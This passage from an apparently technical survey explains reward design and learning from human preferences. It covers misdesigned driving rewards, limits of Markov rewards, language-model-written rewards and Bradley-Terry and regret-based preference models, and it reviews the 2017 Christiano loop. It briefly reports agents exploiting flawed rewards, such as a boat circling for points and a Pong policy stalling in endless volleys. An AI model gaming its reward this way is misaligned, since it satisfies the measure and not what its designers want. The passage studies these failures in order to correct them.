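Designing a reward by trial and error also fits it to the algorithm used to test it. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the creature learned from them, and changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking. The study covers a single toy game, and an hour is a short time to design a reward. But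 real tasks have many more quantities to weigh, and often lack an exact measure of success to test a reward against.

Driving is one control task where written reward functions fail. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning. In 13 of them, the reward clearly included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A car rewarded for not changing lanes may stay close to a pedestrian it should move away from. Rewards can also omit things that matter. If a reward includes progress but not comfort, the car may accelerate and brake harshly.

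The researchers could calculate the total reward that nine papers' reward functions give to two simple outcomes. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions give the crash a higher total. This happens when the reward for completing half the journey is larger than the penalty for crashing.

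They then worked out how much risk each reward tolerates, by finding the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for each outcome. If success scores 100, a crash scores −10 and parking scores 0, then $p$ is 1/11, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking whenever more than one journey in eleven succeeds. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would still beat parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans do. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they agree should not be held to real-world standards.

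A designer might keep the penalty low on purpose, because a car penalised heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. There is little sign that the designers had planned this. Eight papers explained how the rewards were chosen, and in all eight the designers had adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily.

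### Preferences that no such reward can express

Most reward functions are Markov, which means they depend only on the current state (a full description of the situation at one moment) and the current action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some preferences over behaviour, so better measurements and more careful design would not remove every problem.

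One example has two states, A and B, and two actions, 1 and 2. The designer wants the system to use a different action in each state, either 1 in A and 2 in B or the reverse.

The algebra is short if every action moves the system to the other state. Let $a_i$ be the reward for action $i$ in A, let $b_j$ be the reward for action $j$ in B, and let the system start in A. It then repeats the same two steps forever, so the value of the policy that uses $i$ in A and $j$ in B is

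$$V_{ij} = \frac{a_i + \gamma b_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Adding the values of the two good policies gives the same total as adding those of the two bad ones, because each sum contains all four rewards once:

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If both good policies were worth more than both bad ones, the left side would be larger. So no choice of rewards can express the preference. Abel and colleagues give the more familiar example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A person could check this at a glance, but no reward based only on the robot's position and current move can make exactly those four policies the best.

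Learning the reward from people does not avoid the limit, because the same algebra applies whether the reward values are written by hand or learned. The limit also applies when people compare short clips. A judge may prefer two-step clips with different actions to clips with the same action twice. These preferences are consistent, but a reward model that scores each step separately and adds the scores cannot reproduce them.

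Letting the reward depend on past events can solve the problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the limit applies to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. If the state also records the previous action, the designer can give 1 point whenever the action changes. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are practical to learn from in general.

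It is unclear how often the limit matters in practice. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. People rarely want a random set of policies, though. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies more natural cases, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the designer cares about risk. Even so, none of the failures with boats, bricks and cars described above depended on this limit.

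### Language models that write rewards

A language model might be better than people at turning goals into formulas. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available quantities, such as joint angles and object positions. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each. The system scored the policies with a measure of success supplied by the task's designers, then gave GPT-4 the best reward function and a summary of how the value of each term had changed during training. GPT-4 used these to write 16 new versions. With five rounds in each of five runs, the system tested 400 reward functions per task.

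On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's results beat those from reward functions written by the experts who had designed the tasks. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which manually written reward functions had not achieved.

Later systems search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges earlier reward functions in a tree so that the language model can return to promising ones and combine their parts. With the same language model and number of attempts, it averaged 2.68 on seven tasks, compared with 2.00 for Eureka, on a scale where training directly on the success measure scores 0 and the experts' rewards score 1.

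These systems do much to solve the problem of rare rewards when there is a fast simulator and a measure of success, but their first drafts still contain familiar mistakes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write rewards for a game in which an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One version gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. The model's first drafts led to 58.3% success, averaged over ten runs. Up to three rounds of revision, guided by test results and a list of common mistakes, raised this to 97.6%, compared with 100% for the hand-written reward. In a later comparison that included the stronger Claude Opus 5, the benefit of revision varied with the model and the task.

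Whether the search catches an omission depends on the measure of success. A system like Eureka would reject a reward that made the CoastRunners boat circle if success were measured by finishing the race, but would select it if success were measured by the game's score. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) criticise Eureka because it cannot itself define good performance. Their system uses language models to write the measure of success too, from a description of the task. It matched or beat Eureka, although the average reward function it produced failed and finding good ones took several runs. Generating the measure saves the designer work, but the result is the model's estimate of what the designer wants.

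Language models can also avoid the limit that Abel and colleagues proved if the reward code they write can store information from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues let their reward code do this, which is enough to reward a change of action. But code that receives joint angles and object positions still cannot score neatness if nobody can define neatness in those terms. A vision-language model that watches video might be able to judge neatness, though its judgement could differ from a person's.

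Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a success measure may not match what people want, and tested a way to add human judgement. They trained a simulated humanoid to run. After each round, a person described in words what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people then compared a video of this runner with one of a runner trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, which was slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

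## How human judgements are collected and turned into a reward

Most systems that learn from human judgement collect simple responses, such as a choice between two video clips, rather than descriptions of what to change. They then fit a reward model to many such responses. The resulting model depends on the question the judges answer and the formula that links their answers to a reward.

### Forms of judgement

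Suppose a robot arm has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. Someone watching could judge its attempts in several ways. Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, measure what such an answer is worth by how much it reduces the learner's uncertainty. If $\omega$ stands for the numbers that the reward model has to learn and $H$ for uncertainty in bits, the expected gain from an answer $c$ is

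$$\text{gain} = H(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(\omega \mid c)\big]$$

One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin, and a choice among $m$ possible answers supplies at most $\log_2 m$ bits. This sets a ceiling for each form of judgement:

| Form of judgement | Example | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | "The toast is on the plate" | 1 |
| Score on a scale | 4 out of 5 | 2.3 |
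| Curve drawn over a video | A score out of 5 at each of 20 moments | 46 |
| Comparison | "The left attempt is better" | 1 |
| Comparison on named criteria | Left is faster, right is cleaner, and so on for five criteria | 5 |
| Comparison with a reason | "Left, because it is safer", with four reasons to choose from | 3 |

Most answers give the learner less than the maximum possible information, because it learns nothing from an answer it could have predicted and little from a careless one.

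The forms of feedback also differ in how hard they are for the judge to give. Success or failure is easy to decide, but a graceful transfer and a clumsy one get the same label. A score can distinguish them if the judge applies the same standard throughout. Reward sketching, in which the judge draws a curve while the video plays, also shows when things went wrong, but it takes constant attention. A comparison requires no fixed standard, but the judge has to watch two attempts to give one answer. The answer may also be uninformative. Cui and colleagues give the example of a robot that offers two equally bad ways of grasping an object, so that choosing either one doesn't help it learn how to grasp.

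*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports how long some of these judgements took in a video game about driving a car around a track. Labelling a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.66 seconds on average. Comparing two clips took 7.09 seconds, or 7.88 seconds if the judge also had to say whether each clip was safe.

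At those speeds, an hour of labels can provide at most about 3,400 bits, and an hour of comparisons at most about 500. Yet with more than 20 minutes of judging, comparisons produced considerably better driving than labels for the same amount of human time. One likely reason is that neighbouring moments usually deserve the same label, so most labels add little information. The test did not fully isolate the effect of the feedback type, because the labels trained a different kind of reward model.

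### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength $w$, and the probability that option 1 beats option 2 is its share of the total:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}$$

An option three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times in four.

Christiano and colleagues applied this to clips. Their reward model gives a number $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each step, calculated from what the robot observes and what it does, and the reward of a clip is the sum over its steps, $R = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$. Since rewards can be negative but strengths cannot, they set $w = e^{R}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{R_1}$ then gives

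$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two totals. It is 50% when the totals are equal and approaches 100% as clip 1's total grows relative to clip 2's. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

If clip 1 has a total reward of 3 and clip 2 a total reward of 1, the difference is 2 and the model predicts that a judge will choose clip 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The prediction then becomes 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 50%, or 84%.

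Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the answers. For each pair, let $\mu$ be 1 if the judge chose clip 1, 0 if the judge chose clip 2, and 0.5 if the judge called them equally good. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that the judge could not compare. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu \ln P(1 \succ 2) + (1-\mu) \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

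If clip 1 has a total of 3 and clip 2 has a total of 1, with no allowance for random answers, the loss is 0.13 when the judge picks clip 1 and 2.13 when the judge picks clip 2. The slope of the loss with respect to $R_1$ is $P(1 \succ 2) - \mu$, which is −0.12 for the first answer and 0.88 for the second. Training therefore raises the total of clip 1 slightly if the judge picks it, and lowers it more strongly if the judge picks clip 2.

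Each comparison pushes the reward of every step in a clip equally, because the judge has not said which step mattered. The model has to learn this from many comparisons. If judges keep rejecting clips in which the robot falls, but the other movements in those clips also appear in clips they prefer, the training loss is lowest when the fall itself has a low reward.

The allowance for random answers limits how much a single mistake distorts the rewards. If the totals differ by 10 and the judge clicks on the wrong clip, the loss for that pair is 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it.

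### Why comparisons leave the level of the reward open

Suppose someone adds a constant $c$ to the reward of every step. In a clip of $k$ steps the total rises by $kc$, and if both clips have the same length, the difference does not change:

$$(R_1 + kc) - (R_2 + kc) = R_1 - R_2$$

Two reward models that differ only by a constant added at every step predict the same answers, so no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can show which one is right. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero and scaling them to a fixed standard deviation.

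The choice of level is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because the constant then adds the same amount to each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that it can be disastrous if attempts can end early. For example, a vehicle might lose 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. Going straight there in 5 steps gives −5 and wandering for 20 steps gives −20, so the direct route is better. Adding 2 to every step changes these totals to 5 and 20, so the best policy is never to arrive.

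In their experiments with tasks that can end early, Knox and colleagues found that the standard model performed catastrophically badly unless they added a makeshift correction. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing early endings from all their tasks, so that a robot that fell over received a penalty and the attempt continued. Their stated reason, though, was that an ending reveals information about the goal, and they wanted the system to learn only from the judges.

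### Scores and single frames in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the learner does better with comparisons or with scores. They replaced the human judge with a program that had access to the true reward. In one version, the program picked which of two clips had the higher total reward. In the other, it reported a clip's total, and the reward model learned to predict that number.

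Comparisons worked much better than exact totals on the simulated robots, even though an exact total contains far more information. The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varied greatly, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. On Atari games they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed this difficulty. There the two methods often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better. The program's scores were perfectly consistent and human scores would be noisier, so the experiment probably overstates how well scoring would work with people.

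The researchers also tried single frames instead of clips on the simulated robots, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. A still image of Hopper in mid-air does not show which way it is turning. Longer clips gave the learner more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips did not save much of the judge's time, because people took a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

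### Whether people compare summed rewards

The standard model assumes that judges tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues think this assumption is wrong. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the car hits it. In the second, a car about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. Only the scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the larger sum. They suspect that most readers will prefer the second.

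They propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from situation $s$ onwards. A clip in which every decision is the best one has a regret of zero. The probability of preferring clip 1 is again a logistic function, now of the regret of clip 2 minus the regret of clip 1.

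A delivery game these researchers used shows how the two models can give different results. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. If it starts six moves away, its best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44.

- In clip A, it makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin. It has earned −1 and is now eight moves away, where the best it can do is 42. Its regret is 44 − (−1 + 42) = 3.
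- In clip B, it makes two moves towards the destination. It has earned −2 and is now four moves away, where the best it can do is 46. Its regret is 44 − (−2 + 46) = 0.

If judges compare sums, they will choose A 73% of the time. If they compare regret, they will choose B 95% of the time.

The models also differ in how they account for luck. Buying a lottery ticket can turn out well even if it was a bad decision. A judge who looks only at outcomes, and never makes a mistake, will rank winning above not playing and not playing above losing, however large the prize is, so we can't learn from those rankings whether the ticket was worth its price. We can learn this from a judge who goes by regret, because that judge ranks the decisions. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based answers are always enough to identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while answers based on summed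 rewards sometimes are not.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers taught online workers the delivery game, with the rewards given as amounts of money. After excluding those who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model had a modest advantage, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the sum model and 50% for guessing. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there were plenty of comparisons, but the regret model did so more often when there were few.

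Regret has practical drawbacks. The judge has to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task, and the learning algorithm has to estimate $V^*$ again whenever the learned reward changes. Knox and colleagues used a small grid, where repeatedly approximating $V^*$ is feasible.

It may also matter less than it seems if a system wrongly assumes sums. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers judges who go by regret and an algorithm that assumes they add up rewards. Such an algorithm can fit the answers perfectly by learning, for each step,

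$$A^*(s,a) = r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

because the sum of these numbers over a clip is exactly minus its regret. This is the true reward plus a hint of the safe form given earlier, with $\Phi = V^*$ and $\gamma = 1$. The best policy is therefore the same as for the true reward, which may help to explain why the standard method often works. The level is still open, however, so adding a constant to every step can still teach a vehicle never to arrive.

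Researchers can also change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed judges either the sum of rewards or the regret for each clip, and their answers became more consistent with whichever number they saw. This only shows that people can be influenced, because calculating either number requires the true reward, which nobody knows in a real task.

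Training the judges is a more practical option. Groups of ten people learned to calculate either sums or regret, and their answers in the same game shifted towards the measure they had learned. In a new game, the training in sums still had an effect but the training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired the judges. Even so, untrained judges in the new game followed regret more closely than judges trained in sums followed sums.

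Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards sums. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them only slightly towards regret, but with nine people in each group, a small effect would be hard to detect. Rewards learned from either reworded question led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the neutral one. Closer agreement with the preference model did not always improve the learned rewards. In the original game, training judges to compare sums produced worse rewards than leaving them untrained. The researchers attribute this to the standard model's inability to identify some rewards.

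### Adding reasons to comparisons

A judge may prefer a clip because it was safer, faster or smoother, but the preference alone does not show which. One remedy is to record the reason too. In the driving game, Kazantzidis and colleagues gave a preference more weight when the rejected clip was unsafe, setting $\mu$ to 1 if the judge rejected a clip because the car left the road and to 0.75 if both clips were safe and the judge had some other reason.

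With $\mu = 0.75$, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance of that choice, which happens when the totals differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With $\mu = 1$, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the model learns a larger gap between safe and unsafe clips than between fast and slow ones.

With 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than a car trained on plain comparisons. It slowed down in bends and covered less of the track. Judges needed almost the same time for each answer. But they only said which clips were unsafe. The researchers decided how much safety should count by choosing the weights, so a small part of the reward is again written by hand.

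Its accuracy also depends on a small set of answers, those about pairs that include an unsafe clip. Randomising 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips made the driving only slightly worse, but driving performance collapsed when more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were corrupted.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used reasons without assigning them a priority. They collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot steering around obstacles, each with one or more tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Their network predicts both the reward of each step and the judge's tags, using the same internal layer for both. The total loss is

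$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for comparisons and $L_{\text{reason}}$ is the error in predicting the tags. The idea is that a layer that has learned to recognise safe clearance will also give better rewards. The last term, a form of regularisation, discourages rewards that are very large or that jump from one step to the next.

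The robot trained on a written task reward plus a small share of the learned one. Its success rate varied with the terms included in the loss, and with the weight given to the learned reward:

| Terms in the loss | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Comparisons and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% |
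| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Reasons helped, but regularisation helped more and requires no extra work from the judge. Three people who compared the robots' paths without knowing which was which reached a similar verdict. At the lower weight, they preferred the robot trained on comparisons alone in 33% of their choices, compared with 65% when reasons were added, 68% when regularisation was added and 67% when both were. These results offer little evidence that reasons add much once the reward model is properly regularised.

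### Letting judges name the criteria

Judges can give a reason for an overall choice, but sometimes no overall choice makes sense. For example, a robot might plate toast with its gripper fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use a spatula but drop the toast in another. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let judges compare two complete attempts separately on criteria such as hygiene, speed and plating quality, which the judges can name in their own words.

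A single reward model learns from all the answers. It is a vision-language model that receives the name of a criterion along with images of the attempt from two cameras. It gives a score at each moment, taking into account everything up to that point, and adds up the scores. If $l$ is the text of the criterion and $\sigma$ the logistic function, the probability of preferring attempt 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \mid l) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1 \mid l) - r(\tau_2 \mid l)\big)$$

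The method uses the Bradley-Terry model with a different reward for each criterion. The loss sums over all judgements except ties. Because the criterion is text, the reward model can use its language training to treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as roughly the same criterion.

The policy keeps the scores separate too. Its training has three steps:

1. The reward model scores every recorded attempt, good or bad, on a chosen set of criteria. The researchers rescale the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.
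2. The policy learns by imitation to reproduce each attempt, given its scores as part of the text instruction. It might learn what the robot does when speed is 0.5 and hygiene is −2.1.
3. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for the desired scores, such as high speed and high hygiene.

The researchers can then collect new attempts from the improved policy, gather judgements on them and repeat the process.

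They tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, making 20 attempts with each method. The alternatives were imitating the demonstrations, imitating the demonstrations together with later attempts that succeeded, and learning from overall comparisons. The success rates were:

| Task | Imitation | Imitation with successes | Overall comparisons | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
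| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The average gain over the next best method is 38 percentage points. The bowl task favours the new method, because it tests whether an operator can choose among three bowls by asking for different scores. Without that task, the average gain is 33 points. The number of judgements does not explain the result either. For three of the tasks, the researchers collected about as many overall comparisons as separate judgements. Matching the numbers would have cost too much for the shorts task, but they still spent more time collecting overall comparisons than separate judgements.

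The results in simulation were more mixed. When the task was to put bread and a can into the right containers, in the right order and without dropping them, the new method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for overall comparisons. With only three training runs each, that difference is too small to show which is better. In the other task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the demonstrations for that peg were slow, and the only fast ones used the left-hand peg. The new method combined the two and took 253 steps on average, compared with 392 for the policy trained on overall comparisons.

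Averaging the scores seems to lose much of the benefit. When the researchers used the same kind of reward model on the bread-and-can task but weighted each attempt by its average score, the success rate was only 18%. The policy also no longer received the scores as instructions, so averaging may not be the only cause.

For the toast task, judges compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 labels, or about five judgements per pair. Many of the labels were near-synonyms, and the researchers grouped them into six topics. An overall comparison took about 1.85 times as long as each of these judgements, because judges watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it. A pair with five judgements would take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with a single overall comparison.

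Only the toast task really tested letting judges choose the criteria, because the researchers supplied a list for the other three. The results are stronger evidence for judging criteria separately than for letting people invent them. In the shorts task, though, judgements shifted as the robot improved. They first focused on whether the robot made each fold, and later on wrinkles and the final alignment.

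Torne and colleagues note that human judgements remain expensive and that someone has to choose which scores to request from the finished policy. An operator who requests high scores for both speed and care may be asking for a combination that the robot has never come close to achieving. The policy also uses a fixed set of criteria, so it cannot yet account for one that a judge thinks of after training.

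## The training loop and how much human time it needs

A reward model is used in a training loop. Most later work on robots builds on the loop that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. Earlier researchers had also trained systems on people's choices, but only for much simpler tasks.

### Predecessors

In interactive evolution, a person chooses which designs a program uses to produce the next generation. Picbreeder, a website presented in 2008, does this with images. It shows a user a set of images, each generated by a small network (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). The user picks the ones she likes, and the program mixes and randomly alters their networks to make the next set. People usually tire after 10 to 20 rounds, which may be too few to produce anything notable, so Picbreeder lets users continue from images that others have published. By 2011, users had published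 over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 rounds, or about one image for every 20 rounds. The program doesn't build a model of what users like, so it can't make progress without a person choosing images.

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone published in 2009, does build such a model. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, explain, a trainer watches the system and responds to its actions with approval, disapproval or nothing. A model $\hat H(s,a)$ learns to predict the response to action $a$ in situation $s$, and the system always takes the action with the highest prediction:

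$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

This rule looks only one action ahead. If a move pays off much later, the trainer has to know that it will and approve of the move when the system makes it. Christiano and colleagues add that TAMER's tasks were simple enough for the system to learn them fairly quickly.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind. An expert can see whether a swarm behaves well, but can't demonstrate the behaviour or say what reward a single robot deserves. In *APRIL*, the robot makes one complete attempt, the expert ranks it against the best attempt so far, and the algorithm updates its estimate of what the expert values before choosing the next attempt. The estimate is a weighted sum, $J = w \cdot u$, where $u$ lists the share of time the robot spends in each of several typical combinations of sensor and motor readings.

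Their 2011 version chose the next attempt by a rough mixture of high estimated value and novelty. APRIL instead approximates the expected value of whichever attempt the expert will prefer, the new one $x$ or the current best $x^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{J(x),\, J(x^*)\}\big]$$

Suppose the best attempt so far is worth 5. A candidate that is certain to be worth 6 scores 6. A candidate that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9 scores 7, because the expert will keep the old attempt if the new one turns out worse. The algorithm therefore picks the second candidate, although its average value is only 5. With a couple of dozen rankings, APRIL learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill and to choose doses in a simulated cancer treatment.

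Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) asked for judgements of short clips instead of complete attempts. According to Christiano and colleagues, Wilson's team assumed that the reward measured closeness to an unknown target policy, and that this policy was a simple function of hand-written features. They also tested the method only on answers generated from their own model of a judge.

None of these methods could have learned an Atari game from its pixels. A weighted sum of a few features is too simple a reward for that, and the tasks in Akrour's experiments had at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of discrete states. Watching complete attempts also takes a lot of time. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but needed less than ten times as much human time because they used clips instead of complete attempts. Some other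 systems of the period learned only while a person was giving feedback, which is impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours of practice.

### How the 2017 loop works

Christiano and colleagues start with a policy that acts at random and an untrained reward model. Three processes then improve them:

1. The policy practises in a simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
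2. The system cuts pairs of clips from this practice and sends them to a judge, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy's next practice uses the new version.

All three run at once, so the policy keeps practising while the judge decides. The reward therefore changes during practice, and a movement that scored well an hour ago may now score badly. To cope with this, the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from recent practice.

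The timing of the questions is a compromise. A policy that practises on a poor reward model can learn bad habits, so the system needs many comparisons early on. It also needs some later, when the policy does things that no judge has seen. For the simulated robots, the researchers collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began. After $T$ steps of practice, they asked questions at a rate proportional to

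$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate of human comparisons fell to half its initial value after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. On Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old ones did not outweigh new ones.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The system rescales the three networks' rewards to the same average and spread, then averages them. This helps because a few misleading comparisons might cause one network to overrate a movement, but are less likely to affect all three.

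The ensemble also helps to choose the questions. For every pair that a judge sees, the system considers ten candidates and picks those on which the networks disagree most. Suppose three networks give the left clip of one pair a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, and all give the left clip of another pair a 50% chance, perhaps because its clips are equally good. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the judge sees the first because the networks have learned different rewards from the same comparisons, and an answer will show which of them is wrong.

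### Results on tasks with a known reward

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the system and used only to measure the results. On Atari games, they also blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm judged most of the clips, but one of the researchers judged those for two of the eight robot tasks.

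The contractors' instructions were quite specific. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height to break ties. Because they were partly applying a written rule, the results are stronger evidence that the loop works than that people can convey a goal nobody has written down.

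With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted answers from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. But on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, people did better than the program. Their instructions told them to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. With 1,400 scripted answers, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it made the task easier to learn by giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to success.

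The seven Atari games were harder. Judges made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and each clip lasted 25 steps. In total they saw about 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or 0.55% of the practice. Results varied by game:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted answers were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, training with a scripted judge came near that level but took longer.
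- In Breakout and Space Invaders, it improved substantially but never caught up.
- In Enduro, a driving game, human judgement beat the true reward. The game gives points for passing other cars, which a beginner rarely manages by chance. People also rewarded any progress towards passing one.

On most games, people's answers were about as useful as scripted ones or slightly less so, and training on them often gave results similar to training on 40% fewer scripted answers. Some contractors made mistakes, different contractors judging the same run disagreed, and they worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the comparisons on some stages of training. Q\*bert was the clear failure with human judges. The system did learn the game from a scripted judge, so the reinforcement learning algorithm can't have been the main obstacle. This fits the suggestion that short clips of the game confuse people.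 Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

### Behaviours without a reward function

The researchers used the loop for three behaviours that had no reward function. Hopper learned its series of backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to judge. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the system to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly level much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted this.

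OpenAI reports that Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. If its clips lasted 1.5 seconds, as in the other robot experiments, the 900 pairs add up to 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of that practice. The judging took less time than the two hours spent on the backflip formula, not counting the time it took to build the judging system. The researchers could reuse that system for the other two behaviours, whereas the formula is useful only for backflips.

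The researchers themselves judged the clips for all three behaviours. They knew how the algorithm worked and what it needed, so someone without that knowledge might have needed more comparisons. The evidence of success is a set of videos that nobody outside the team rated. The flips are easy to recognise, which is some reassurance, but the videos can't show how often another judge would have got the same result.

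### Why judgements have to follow the policy

Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of the system by removing them one at a time. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start and none during training. On Pong, a simple version of table tennis, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same movements.

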